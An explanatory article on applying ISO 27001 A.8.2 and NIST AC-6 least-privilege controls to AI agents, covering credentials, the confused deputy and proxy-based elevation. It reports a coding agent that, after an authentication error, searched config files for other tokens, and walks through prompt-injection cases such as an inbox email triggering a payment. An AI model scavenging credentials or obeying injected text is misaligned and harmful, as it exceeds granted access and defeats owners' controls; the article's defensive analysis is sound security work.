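# Least privilege and privileged access management for AI agents under ISO 27001 A.8.2 and NIST AC-6

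## What do ISO 27001 A.8.2 and NIST AC-6 require?

Least privilege is the principle that a user or program gets only the access its assigned task needs. Privileged access management (PAM) is narrower and covers the processes and software an organisation uses to approve, issue, time-limit, log and review its most powerful access rights. Two widely used documents turn these ideas into requirements. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management, covers privileged access rights in control A.8.2. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers least privilege in control AC-6. Neither control mentions AI agents, but organisations that deploy agents have to apply both to them.

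A company might connect an assistant to an employee's mailbox, a shared file store, the service that hosts the company's source code, and the customer database. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning a language model that plans and carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call, such as one that reads a file, runs a database query or sends an email. The model only produces text, so the software around it recognises a tool request in that text, runs the tool and feeds the result back. The software accesses each of the four systems by presenting a credential, which is a secret or token that lets its holder exercise granted permissions. A permission is one authorised operation on one resource, so reading the mailbox and sending from it are separate permissions.

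Many of the agent's permissions are ordinary ones that any employee in the same job would hold. A privileged access right, by contrast, lets the holder change settings, permissions or security controls. Suppose the agent's token for the code host also lets it turn off the rule that a second person must review each change, and its database account can create other accounts. The agent then has privileged rights on two of its four systems, even if nobody meant it to use them.

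### The 1975 principle

Least privilege has applied to programs as well as users from the start. The usual statement of it is the sixth of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: each program and each user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident or error. It also keeps interactions among privileged programs to the minimum needed for correct operation, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know". In their view, the eight principles "serve best as warnings" rather than laws, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second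 look. The two standards turned this design heuristic into a requirement.

### ISO 27001, control A.8.2

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and controls through which an organisation protects its information. Outside auditors certify organisations against it. Its Annex A lists 93 reference controls, and A.8.2 is one sentence long. AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.2* gives it as: "The allocation and use of privileged access rights shall be restricted and managed." (ISO sells its standards, so the wording in free circulation comes from compliance firms. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.2 Privileged Access Rights* prints the sentence with "should", the form that belongs to ISO's separate guidance standard.)

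The sentence covers two things, who receives a powerful right and what the holder then does with it, but it sets no thresholds or time limits. The detail is in that guidance standard, ISO/IEC 27002:2022, under the same number, 8.2. The purpose given there is to limit privileged access to authorised people, software components and services, so ISO too counts software among the possible holders. High Table counts twelve elements in the guidance, and The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.2* paraphrases them all. An organisation should:

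- work out who needs privileged access to each operating system, database platform, application or process;
- grant that access as the need arises and event by event, only to people competent for the work, and at the minimum for their role;
- run an approval process that settles who may approve, withhold every privilege until approval, and keep a record of all privileges granted;
- set expiry conditions for privileged rights and enforce them;
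- make holders aware of their privileges and of when they are working in privileged mode, for instance through dedicated identities, interface settings or separate equipment;
- authenticate holders more strongly than for normal access, possibly once more just before privileged work;
- review holders regularly, and after any reorganisation, to confirm that duties, role and competence still justify the access;
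- avoid generic administrator accounts such as "root" where the system permits, and protect their credentials;
- elevate privileges temporarily, for the length of an approved change or activity, in place of permanent privilege;
- log all privileged access for audit;
- give each person a separate privileged identity and never share one, although administrators may group identities to manage them more easily;
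- keep privileged identities for administration, and use a normal identity for everyday work such as email and browsing.

For privileged work, the ISO guidance on temporary elevation favours just-in-time access over standing access, a distinction that matters a good deal for agents. The organisation grants just-in-time access for one task and then withdraws it, whereas standing access is permanent. Security staff often call just-in-time access "break glass", and PAM software frequently automates it.

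According to ISMS.online, a compliance software firm, control 8.2 replaced control 9.2.3 of the 2013 edition and added explicit guidance on re-authentication, "break glass" windows, thorough logs, and restricting privileged rights to administrative tasks. ISMS.online also says the 2022 text does not explicitly require a different user ID for privileged work. This seems to conflict with the last item in The Art of Service's list, which has administrators use a separate normal identity for everything else. Secondary accounts of ISO standards sometimes disagree like this, and an auditor will rely on the purchased text.

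An organisation decides whether to adopt A.8.2 by assessing its risks and choosing controls to treat them. Clause 6.1.3 then requires it to compare those controls with Annex A, to check for omissions, and to write a Statement of Applicability. As The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 8.2* explains, this statement records whether each reference control is included or excluded, why, and whether it has been implemented. An organisation could in principle exclude A.8.2, but one with any administrators would struggle to justify that. Much more often, organisations use their discretion to decide how to meet the control. The twelve items are guidance, so two certified companies can handle the same agent differently, provided that each restricts and manages privileged rights and can show an auditor how.

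### NIST SP 800-53, control AC-6

AC-6, part of the access control (AC) family in NIST SP 800-53, requires organisations to employ least privilege. Users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", may have only the authorised access that is necessary for the tasks the organisation has assigned. Each access must therefore be both authorised and necessary. If an administrator gives an agent permission to delete a code repository, that permission is authorised, but it still fails AC-6 if no assigned task requires it.

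The quoted words extend the control to software. An agent that sorts an employee's mail is, on an ordinary reading, a process acting on behalf of a user. NIST adds in its discussion of the control that system processes should run at privilege levels no higher than necessary for "organizational missions or business functions", and that organisations should consider creating additional processes, roles and accounts where least privilege calls for them. The control itself refers to assigned tasks, and a business function such as customer support is much broader than a single task. An organisation that limits a process to what the function requires may therefore leave it with far more access than the task requires.

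AC-6 has ten control enhancements, which are numbered additions that strengthen or specify a control. Many contain blanks that each organisation fills in, such as which roles may hold privileged accounts or how often reviews take place. In a companion volume, SP 800-53B, NIST sorts controls and enhancements into baselines, which are starting sets for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Impact means the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, makes its own selection from the same catalogue. FedRAMP's *Access Control* assigns controls to classes, of which Class D is the most demanding.

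| Control or enhancement | Requirement in brief | NIST baselines | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 Least privilege | Allow only authorised access that assigned tasks need | Moderate, high | C, D |
| (1) Authorize access to security functions | Authorise specified people or roles to reach specified security functions and security-relevant information | Moderate, high | C, D |
| (2) Non-privileged access for nonsecurity functions | Have privileged users switch to an ordinary account or role for other work | Moderate, high | C, D |
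| (3) Network access to privileged commands | Permit it only for compelling operational needs, and document the reason | High | D |
| (4) Separate processing domains | Use separate domains, such as virtual machines, to allocate privileges more finely | None | None |
| (5) Privileged accounts | Restrict them to specified personnel or roles | Moderate, high | C, D |
| (6) Privileged access by non-organizational users | Prohibit it | None | None |
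| (7) Review of user privileges | Check at a set frequency that privileges are still needed, and reassign or remove them if not | Moderate, high | C, D |
| (8) Privilege levels for code execution | Stop specified software from running at a higher privilege level than the user who runs it | None | D |
| (9) Log use of privileged functions | Record each execution of a privileged function | Moderate, high | C, D |
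| (10) Prohibit non-privileged users from executing privileged functions | Prevent it | Moderate, high | C, D |

The low baseline, the starting point for low-impact systems, omits AC-6. It includes account management (AC-2) and access enforcement (AC-3), so the organisation must decide who has an account and make the system enforce that decision, but the baseline does not require it to limit each account to the access its task needs.

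Enhancement (8), which is also in no NIST baseline, addresses programs that need elevated privileges to work. NIST warns that if such a program has more privilege than the people who invoke it, those people may indirectly gain more privilege than the organisation assigned to them. An agent that serves a whole department through one powerful service account fits this description. FedRAMP requires the enhancement only in Class D, where it applies to "any software except software explicitly documented".

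The meaning of "privileged" depends partly on how the organisation defines the values NIST leaves open. NIST's examples of security functions include creating system accounts, configuring permissions, choosing which events to audit and setting intrusion detection parameters. Its examples of privileged functions include disabling or circumventing security controls and administering cryptographic keys. For enhancement (1), FedRAMP defines security functions much more broadly, as "all functions not publicly accessible". Under that definition, much of the routine work inside a system would need explicit authorisation.

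Organisations start with a NIST baseline and tailor it by removing controls, substituting compensating ones or adding others. To remove a control, they must record the rationale in the system's security plan and have responsible officials approve it. ISO's Statement of Applicability similarly provides a written justification for every departure, but an ISO organisation chooses controls based on its risks and then checks them against the list, while a NIST user starts with the list and adjusts it to the risks. The NIST baselines do not account for some conditions, including insider threats and systems that communicate across different security domains. Where those conditions exist, NIST expects that additional controls will probably be necessary.

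The text of AC-6 has been stable. NIST published the fifth revision of the catalogue in September 2020, and the current version is Release 5.2.0 of 27 August 2025, which grew out of work on deploying software patches and updates securely. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists the changes in that release, and AC-6 is not among them. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016, last updated July 2026) shows no later release and confirms that the baselines did not change. Release 5.2.0 did revise the discussion of a related entry, SA-8(14), which also lists least privilege, as a principle for the engineers who design a system.

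### How the two controls compare

The main difference is that A.8.2 covers only privileged access rights, while AC-6 covers all access. If the agent in the example reads customer records through an ordinary database account, A.8.2 does not apply to that access, however many records the account exposes. AC-6 does apply, so the organisation has to show that an assigned task requires the records. If the same account can create other accounts, both controls apply.

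ISO 27001 covers ordinary access in other Annex A controls. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27002:2022*, a crosswalk that matches the controls of one standard to those of another, maps AC-6 to five ISO controls: access control (5.15), access rights (5.18), privileged access rights (8.2), information access restriction (8.3) and the use of privileged utility programs (8.18). An organisation that has met only A.8.2 has therefore covered just part of AC-6.

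The mapping from ISO 8.2 to NIST is also loose. The Art of Service maps ISO 8.2 to twelve controls in FedRAMP's former Moderate baseline, and only five of those are AC-6 or its enhancements. The others include account management and restrictions on who may handle audit records. The list omits AC-6(7) on reviews and AC-6(9) on logging, even though the ISO guidance contains an item on each. NIST offers its own crosswalk to ISO/IEC 27001:2022 but cautions users not to assume equivalence from such tables, because mappings are not always one-to-one and the analysis behind them can be subjective.

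The ISO guidance also has items on expiry and temporary elevation, whereas the text of AC-6 sets no time limit. Its enhancements rely on periodic review to find privileges that are no longer needed. An organisation could argue that a right is no longer "necessary" once the task is over, and that AC-6 therefore implies just-in-time access, but the control does not explicitly require it.

### What both controls presuppose

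Both controls work only if someone can describe the task before granting access. AC-6 limits access to what assigned tasks require. The ISO guidance ties it to a role and, for temporary elevation, to an approved change or activity. Without that description, "necessary" has no definite meaning, and an approver who cannot foresee the steps involved has good reason to grant broad access. A payroll program runs the same few operations each month, but an agent told to "sort out this customer's complaint" chooses its operations as it goes.

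The controls also depend on knowing who holds privileged access. The ISO guidance rules out shared privileged identities, and AC-6(5) restricts privileged accounts to specified personnel or roles. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives an authorisation a "principal" and described it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Reviews and logs are of little use if the organisation cannot tell which principal acted, as happens when an agent works under an employee's credential.

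Finally, reviewers need a list of rights that they can read and judge. The ISO guidance calls for a record of all privileges granted, and AC-6(7) calls for a periodic check that each is still needed. Even for conventional systems, such a list doesn't fully show what someone could access. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that checking present access isn't enough to tell whether a person could ever reach a file, because the person might be able to change who has access, or change who may make that change, and so on up the chain.

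A reviewer could find a good reason for each of the example agent's permissions to read mail, open shared files, query customer records and send messages. Neither A.8.2 nor AC-6 expressly requires the reviewer to work out what those permissions allow in combination, although NIST's separate controls on information flow (AC-4) and separation of duties (AC-5) come closer to addressing this.

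## How does an agent come to hold authority over many systems?

An agent gains authority each time somebody connects it to another system and supplies a credential for that system. Many agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools offered by servers. The server usually holds the credential and presents it to the underlying service, such as a code host or a database. That service applies its ordinary access rules, which its administrators wrote for people and conventional software.

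### Acting for a user, or under its own identity

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get authority. A user can delegate it so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or an organisation can issue it to the agent's own identity. A single agent may depend on both. The company assistant described earlier might read an employee's mailbox through the employee's login and query the customer database through an account named "support-agent". In either case, whoever issues the credential fixes the agent's authority at that moment. The planner, the component that chooses the agent's actions, normally cannot check how much authority the agent holds.

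Most deployments have more parties than one user and one agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arrange them in five layers of principals:

- Layer 0 is the human user, whose request starts the work and who is the source of legitimate authority.
- Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, sets its policies and provides its credentials.
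- Layer 2 is the orchestrator agent, the main model, which interprets the task and selects tools.
- Layer 3 consists of sub-agents, which the orchestrator starts for parts of the task.
- Layer 4 consists of tool endpoints, meaning the mailboxes, databases and other services that carry out the operations.

The hierarchy comes from a literature review, so it is a way to organise the problem, not a finding about how deployed systems behave. Its main rule is that every action should trace back to, and stay within, what a person at Layer 0 delegated. The operator also matters because it may forbid something the user asks for, or expose a tool that a particular user has no right to use.

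Layer 4 has two roles. A mailbox, for example, is a service that the agent needs permission to read, and it also contains text that outsiders wrote. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps of the same system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it can go.

### Credentials in practice

A service can record more or less of this structure depending on the credential it receives. The simplest is a copied user session, in which the agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in, or reuses the cookie that keeps the user signed in. A personal access token is a string that the user generates and software presents in place of a password. A static API key is a fixed secret that a service issues to an account or application. A shared service account is a software login that several programs or users may use. An OAuth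 grant lets an application use part of a user's account without receiving the password. A cloud role is a set of permissions that a cloud platform attaches to running software. The platform issues temporary credentials for the role.

In the table below, the entries on GitHub tokens are based on GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, and much of the rest is based on a comparison by Surapani and colleagues.

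| Credential | Who appears in the log | How long it lasts | How finely an organisation can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied user session | The user | Until the session expires or the user signs out | Hardly at all; it carries whatever the user can do in that application |
| Personal access token, GitHub classic | The user who created it | Until its expiry date, if it has one; GitHub deletes it after a year without use | By broad scopes, which apply to every repository the user can reach |
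| Personal access token, GitHub fine-grained | The user who created it | 1 to 366 days, or without limit | By owner, by repository and by individual permission |
| Static API key | The account or application that owns the key | Until somebody revokes it | Coarsely, usually by account or endpoint |
| Shared service account | The account, whoever caused the action | Usually standing | By the account's role, which has to cover the work of everyone who uses it |
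| OAuth grant | Potentially both the user and the application | Depends on the deployment | By scope, such as reading files or sending email |
| Cloud role | The agent's role, without the person behind the request | Short, with automatic renewal | By operation and resource |

An agent that uses a copied session or a personal access token impersonates the user, so a comment it posts appears under the user's name. A delegated credential instead identifies both the user and the agent. OAuth makes this possible because it treats the user and the application as separate parties, and its token exchange extension can pass both identities to other services.

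Cloud roles have the reverse problem. Surapani and colleagues examined the agent services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and concluded that the downstream service receives the agent's identity but not the limits of what a person delegated to it. The log then correctly names the agent but doesn't show whether a user with the right to request the action did so.

Static keys are worse for attribution because anyone with the key can use it. The service cannot tell whether a request comes from the intended agent, an attacker who copied the key, or the agent following instructions that someone planted in a document. The problem grows when employees set up unregistered agents, which Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents. These often use shared keys or credentials left in a local configuration file, so the service's log may contain only a generic key.

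For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, which gives the software its own identity. Parkinson and colleagues point out that such an app can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. The short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. But if the software can request a new token whenever the old one expires, the agent still has standing access in practice, because the permissions behind the tokens remain.

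Even the more precise credentials usually allow more than a task needs, because they describe operations. An OAuth scope for sending email doesn't specify the recipient, contents or purpose. The gap is widest for copied sessions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, that the work is done. The agent should only be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but a signed-in browser gives it access to everything else in GitLab and in the user's session. The user's next instruction might also need a different set of permissions.

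### Effective authority

The access a single credential gives is often the intersection of two or more sets of permissions. For example, a GitHub token can do only what its owner may do, and only within the scopes the owner gave it. If a user who does not own an organisation creates a token with the scope for administering organisations, the token gives no administrative access.

Across several credentials, however, permissions add up. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the set of operations on resources that it can cause at a given time, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. If $R_t$ is the set of credentials within reach at time $t$, and $P(c)$ is the set of permissions that credential $c$ carries, then effective authority is their union:

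$$E_t = \bigcup_{c \in R_t} P(c)$$

Adding a credential can never reduce an agent's total set of permissions. Narrowing one credential does not remove permissions that another grants. For example, if an administrator removes write access from the agent's own database account, but the agent can still work through an employee's signed-in session, the agent can write whatever that employee can write.

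The hard part is working out what belongs in $R_t$. GitHub's MCP server, for example, connects agents to GitHub. GitHub (2026) advises users who run the server on their own machine to store the token in an environment variable or a local file, and notes that some applications require the token itself in a configuration file. An agent with a tool that reads local files or runs commands may be able to find the token and use it directly. The server's read-only mode switches off every tool that can write, but the token keeps its write permission, so the mode would not stop an agent that used the token outside the server.

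For the same reason, the length of the tool list is a poor guide to an agent's authority. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the server would detect the scopes of a classic token and hide the tools the token could not use. Calls to those tools would have failed anyway, so the change makes the list more accurate without changing the agent's authority.

An agent can also act through software that has its own credentials. The server offers an optional tool that starts a GitHub Actions workflow, an automated job such as a test or a deployment. Workflows can use secrets that the repository's maintainers have stored for them. An agent that starts a deployment can therefore change systems for which it has no credentials, and a reviewer who looks only at the agent's token would miss those systems.

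An agent's effective authority also changes over time. A classic token covers all the repositories its owner can reach, so it covers more when the owner joins another project, without anyone issuing a new credential. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar drift in tools, where one person approves an agent to read a calendar and another later connects it to email or payments. They recommend fresh approval after each such change, and an inventory that records which tools each agent can call, which sources can influence it and who is accountable for it.

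It may not yet be possible to count all the authority an agent holds. Parkinson and colleagues note that a component that issues credentials can measure only the authority it has issued, while tool servers may retain tokens or already hold credentials that the component has no record of. They list sound accounting for effective authority as an open research question.

### One GitHub token

A coding assistant might connect to GitHub through the MCP server, using a classic token with the "repo" scope. Parkinson and colleagues counted the tools in the server's August 2026 release and found that this token gives the agent about 40, including 16 that can write. These tools work on every repository the user can access. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools on that repository, presumably one to list the issues and one to read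 them.

If the user can reach 50 repositories, as in a worked example from the same paper, 40 tools make 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and 800 of those allow writing. The task needs two of the 2,000 combinations, or one in a thousand.

This count is rough because some tools do not act on a repository, such as the one that fetches the user's profile, and others bundle several operations. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged the tools for creating and updating issues into one, and did the same for adding, removing and reordering sub-issues. The number of tools fell, but the agent could still do everything it could do before. Someone reviewing an agent's access by counting its tools could mistake such a change for a reduction in access.

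Classic scopes give the user little room to limit the agent's access. According to GitHub, the tool that fetches the details of a workflow run and the tool that starts a run both require the repo scope. A user who wants the agent only to view runs has to give it a token that can also start them.

A fine-grained token could restrict the agent to reading issues in the one repository, although all such tokens also include read access to every public repository on GitHub. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens wherever possible but lists several current limitations, which give people a practical reason to keep the broader classic tokens. Each fine-grained token covers only one user's or organisation's resources, so an employee who needs the agent to work across two organisations must manage two tokens or use a classic one. Fine-grained tokens also cannot be used to contribute to public repositories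 of which the user is not a member, as much open-source work requires.

Broad access comes partly from default settings. By default, the GitHub Tools for reading from within a workflow can read the current repository and all public ones. The user has to set up additional authentication before the tools can read any other private repository.

### The confused deputy

Unneeded permissions would matter less if only the user could cause the agent to use them. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), in which Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

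Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, where the compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file. To let it write that file, the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

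Hardy could not trace the fault to any one line of code. The output routine had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Making the compiler reject file names in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, and checking only for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. He concluded that the compiler was using two authorities, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

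Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some of the company's applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. Under that design, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing records cannot give the compiler a capability for them.

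Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal version. Let $Priv(X)$ be the set of privileges that $X$ holds, where a privilege $(o, r)$ is an operation $o$ on a resource $r$. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a privilege $(o, r)$ such that:

1. $(o, r) \notin Priv(U)$, so the user lacks the privilege;
2. $(o, r) \in Priv(D)$, so the deputy has it;
3. $U$ sends a request to $D$;
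4. as a consequence of the request, $D$ executes $(o, r)$.

In Tymshare's case, $o$ is writing and $r$ is the billing file. Gallo also shows that this outcome remains possible in any system that accepts any credential covering an operation, regardless of which request led to the operation. Tying a token cryptographically to its rightful holder does not help, because here the rightful holder is the one using it. An agent with credentials for four systems is in a similar position to the compiler, but has more authorities to mix up.

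### When the request is inside a document

In the agent version, the request can arrive in text the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a public issue. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats such text as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues list two further differences from Hardy's case. The agent decides by running a probabilistic model whose behaviour depends on its prompt, and the authority it uses is spread across users, operators, sub-agents and services.

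They trace an example through the five layers. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the orchestrator treats it as part of the work. It passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary. The sub-agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the credential but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

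Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to agents. The compiler's programmers knew which file name came from the user and which was their own, so they could have written code that kept the two authorities apart. An agent has the user's request and the stranger's email in the same context, and the model chooses each action based on both. Capabilities would stop the agent from using any authority it had no reference to. But if the task requires references to both the inbox and the payment tool, an email can still mislead the agent into using the payment tool.

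### An agent with exactly its user's rights

An agent that has more rights than the person using it fits the formal definition. The department-wide agent mentioned under AC-6(8) is one example. An employee who has no access to salary records asks it a question, and it looks up the answer in those records. The request causes the agent to use a privilege the employee lacks, with no attacker involved.

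Giving the agent exactly its user's rights prevents the user from gaining access through the agent, because the first two conditions contradict each other when $Priv(D) = Priv(U)$. It does not prevent an outsider from doing so. Let $U$ now stand for an outsider who writes an issue in a public repository and cannot read the user's private repositories, which the agent can read. If the agent reads the issue and follows an instruction in it to open a private repository, all four conditions hold again, provided that a planted instruction counts as a request. The code host allows the access because it checks whether the user may read the private repository, and the user may.

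*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. If an agent deletes a file because its user wants to tidy up, the action is legitimate, but if it does so because a web page told it to, the agent is under attack, even though the tool call and the credential are identical. A system can only distinguish these cases if it knows which input caused the action. The paper defines a function that would supply this information, but presents it as a theoretical requirement because the cause lies in the workings of a neural network and defenders can only infer it.

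Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 real attacks on agent systems to identify which security principles each one violated. They recorded a violation of least privilege in only four, so an agent can evidently be exploited even when its rights are not obviously excessive. They chose this small set of cases to illustrate different weaknesses, so the proportion itself means little.

An agent with its user's rights can also do damage by mistake. The user may have had the right to delete a repository for years without using it, but an agent that misreads a request can use that right immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted least privilege to contain this kind of accident.

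The user's full rights are therefore too broad a limit for most tasks. In Gallo's proposed model, the person making a request selects a subset of their privileges, and no later step can exceed that subset. A smaller subset gives more protection. If it contains everything the user may do, an injected instruction can use all of it, whereas a request to summarise issues could carry permission only to read the issues of one repository. Parkinson and colleagues argue that a token with read access to a single repository would have prevented an attack that researchers reported in 2025, in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code.

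## How do the privileged access clauses apply to an agent?

A.8.2 matters little for an agent that holds only a read-only token for one repository. It matters more for the company assistant described earlier, which has privileged rights on the code host and the database, so the company has to manage it much as it manages a human administrator. PAM software already automates most of that work for people. Some of its routines work for an agent with little change, but others rely on assumptions about people that do not hold for software.

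The table lists each requirement, its usual form for a person, and a workable form for an agent. Neither standard prescribes the evidence in the last column, but an auditor could reasonably ask for it.

| Requirement | Usual practice for a person | Equivalent for an agent | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and named owner | Account linked to a personnel record | Registry entry with owner, purpose, tools and credentials | The registry, compared with the agents and keys in use |
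| Approval before access | Manager and system owner sign off a request | Sign-off on a fixed list of tools, permissions and users | Approvals dated before the first use of each right |
| Expiry | Elevation for an approved change; removal when the person leaves | Short-lived tokens for each task | Records of token lifetimes; a list of credentials with no expiry date |
| Stronger authentication | Second factor, repeated before privileged work | Signed proof from a key that only this agent can use | A test in which a copied token fails |
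| Separate identities | One administrator account per person | One identity per agent, with the user named alongside | A search for credentials that several agents or people use |
| No everyday use | Ordinary account for mail and browsing | Different agents for reading outside text and for privileged work | A list of the sources each privileged agent reads |
| Logging | Recorded administrator session | Record of each tool call with agent, user and task | Sample actions traced back to the original request |
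| Periodic review | Owner reconfirms access at set intervals | Review at set intervals and after each change of tools, model or users | Review records that show which rights the reviewer removed |

### Inventory, ownership and approval

Personnel records give an organisation most of its inventory of human users, including each person's manager and eventual leaving date, but agents have no such records by default. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends a trusted registry that binds each agent's identity to an authorised role. Systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and staff should regularly compare it with the agents that are running. For A.8.2, each entry would also need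 to list the agent's privileged rights, and it makes sense to name a person who can switch the agent off.

A registry misses the shadow agents that employees set up on their own. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of August 2026 that draws on public comments, notes that agents on users' own machines make a central registry hard to maintain. An auditor who compares the registry with active accounts will not find agents that run under an employee's own login. Laptop software inventories and lists of the applications that employees have connected to their accounts are more likely to reveal them.

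Before a person receives a privileged right, the approver considers the person's role and competence. For an agent, the approver can examine a list of tools, permissions, data sources and permitted users, with test results as evidence of competence. It is much harder to predict which rights the agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed".

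Even a sound approval can go out of date. In one scenario from the six agencies, an organisation deploys an agent that sorts customer support tickets. It adds a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions to call sensitive account-management functions. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation again at every request, through one central policy service. Approval then sets the limits of an agent's access, and each check decides whether the agent may use that access at the time of the request. The agencies also advise organisations to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, since that would let an agent bypass the approver.

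### Vaults, proxies and temporary elevation

Many PAM products keep administrator passwords in a vault. The vault releases a password to an authorised person for one session and changes it afterwards, so nobody keeps a working copy. Releasing a secret to an agent this way is riskier because once the secret is in the agent's context or in a file it can read, the agent may copy it into a log, a message or another tool call.

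Agents may also search for secrets. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A coding agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens, which someone might have issued for different work.

A proxy avoids both problems by holding the credential and acting for the agent. It could work as follows:

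1. The agent asks the proxy to carry out an operation, such as changing the review rule on one repository, and proves its own identity.
2. The proxy checks whether this agent may perform this operation on this repository for the current user and task.
3. If the operation needs a privileged right, the proxy requests a short-lived token that covers only that operation. A written policy or a person approves or refuses the request.
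4. The proxy attaches the token, sends the request to the code host and returns the result without the token.
5. The proxy records what happened and revokes the token when the task ends, if it has not already expired.

The agent never receives the token, so it cannot leak it or use it outside the proxy, as it could with the locally stored GitHub token in the previous section. These benefits disappear if the agent has another route to the code host, for example through a signed-in browser. The proxy also concentrates credentials in one place, so it needs at least as much protection as the agents it serves.

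The third step is just-in-time elevation. Suppose the assistant changes repository settings five times a week, for ten minutes each time. Standing access would keep that right active all week (10,080 minutes), whereas just-in-time access keeps it active for only 50 minutes, or about 0.5% of the time. Someone who steals the agent's ordinary credential at a random moment will therefore usually find no active privileged right.

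The risk from prompt injection falls by less than that percentage suggests. An injected instruction can take effect during one of the ten-minute windows or lead the agent to request an elevation. The agent would also write the justification, and a language model can produce a plausible one for almost anything. The approver should therefore compare the request with something the agent did not write, such as the user's original message or an open change ticket.

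If a token expires halfway through a long job, the job fails, so engineers are tempted to let the agent renew it automatically, which amounts to standing access. A better rule is to renew the token only while the ticket is open and revoke it when the ticket closes. The six agencies similarly recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions.

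### Authentication and separate identities

A human administrator might enter a password and then confirm the login on a phone. Giving an agent a second secret achieves little if both secrets are in the same configuration file, so stronger authentication for software relies on cryptographic keys. NIST's staff mention one such protocol, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). The issuer binds a token to a private key, and the software signs each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

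The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. They also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

These checks, like any token tied to its rightful holder, don't stop an agent that is following instructions in a malicious email. Authenticating again before privileged work also gives a person a moment to reconsider what they are about to do, but signing has no such effect on an agent.

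The rule against shared accounts is easier to apply to agents. According to NIST staff, people commonly let agents use their personal or company credentials. Companies that sell identity products generally favour a separate identity for each agent. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises filings to NIST in which Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others supported unique credentials that services can verify, limited authorisation and very fast revocation. These firms stand to sell the systems that would provide such identities, but the accountability argument for separate identities follows directly from the ISO guidance.

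A separate identity for an agent is not always enough to identify who requested an action. If an agent serves 50 employees under its own name, any of them could have made the request behind a given log entry, unless the agent uses a delegated credential.

### Privileged agents that read mail and the web

Both the ISO guidance and AC-6(2) separate privileged accounts from everyday work. This way, if a human administrator opens a malicious attachment from an ordinary account, the malware starts with only that account's rights.

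Giving an agent two identities does not produce the same separation. Suppose the assistant reads mail under an ordinary identity, then switches to a privileged one to change repository settings. The email stays in its context after the switch, so the model may use its privileged rights to follow an instruction in the email. The log would still show two correctly separated accounts, and the organisation would appear to have met the requirement.

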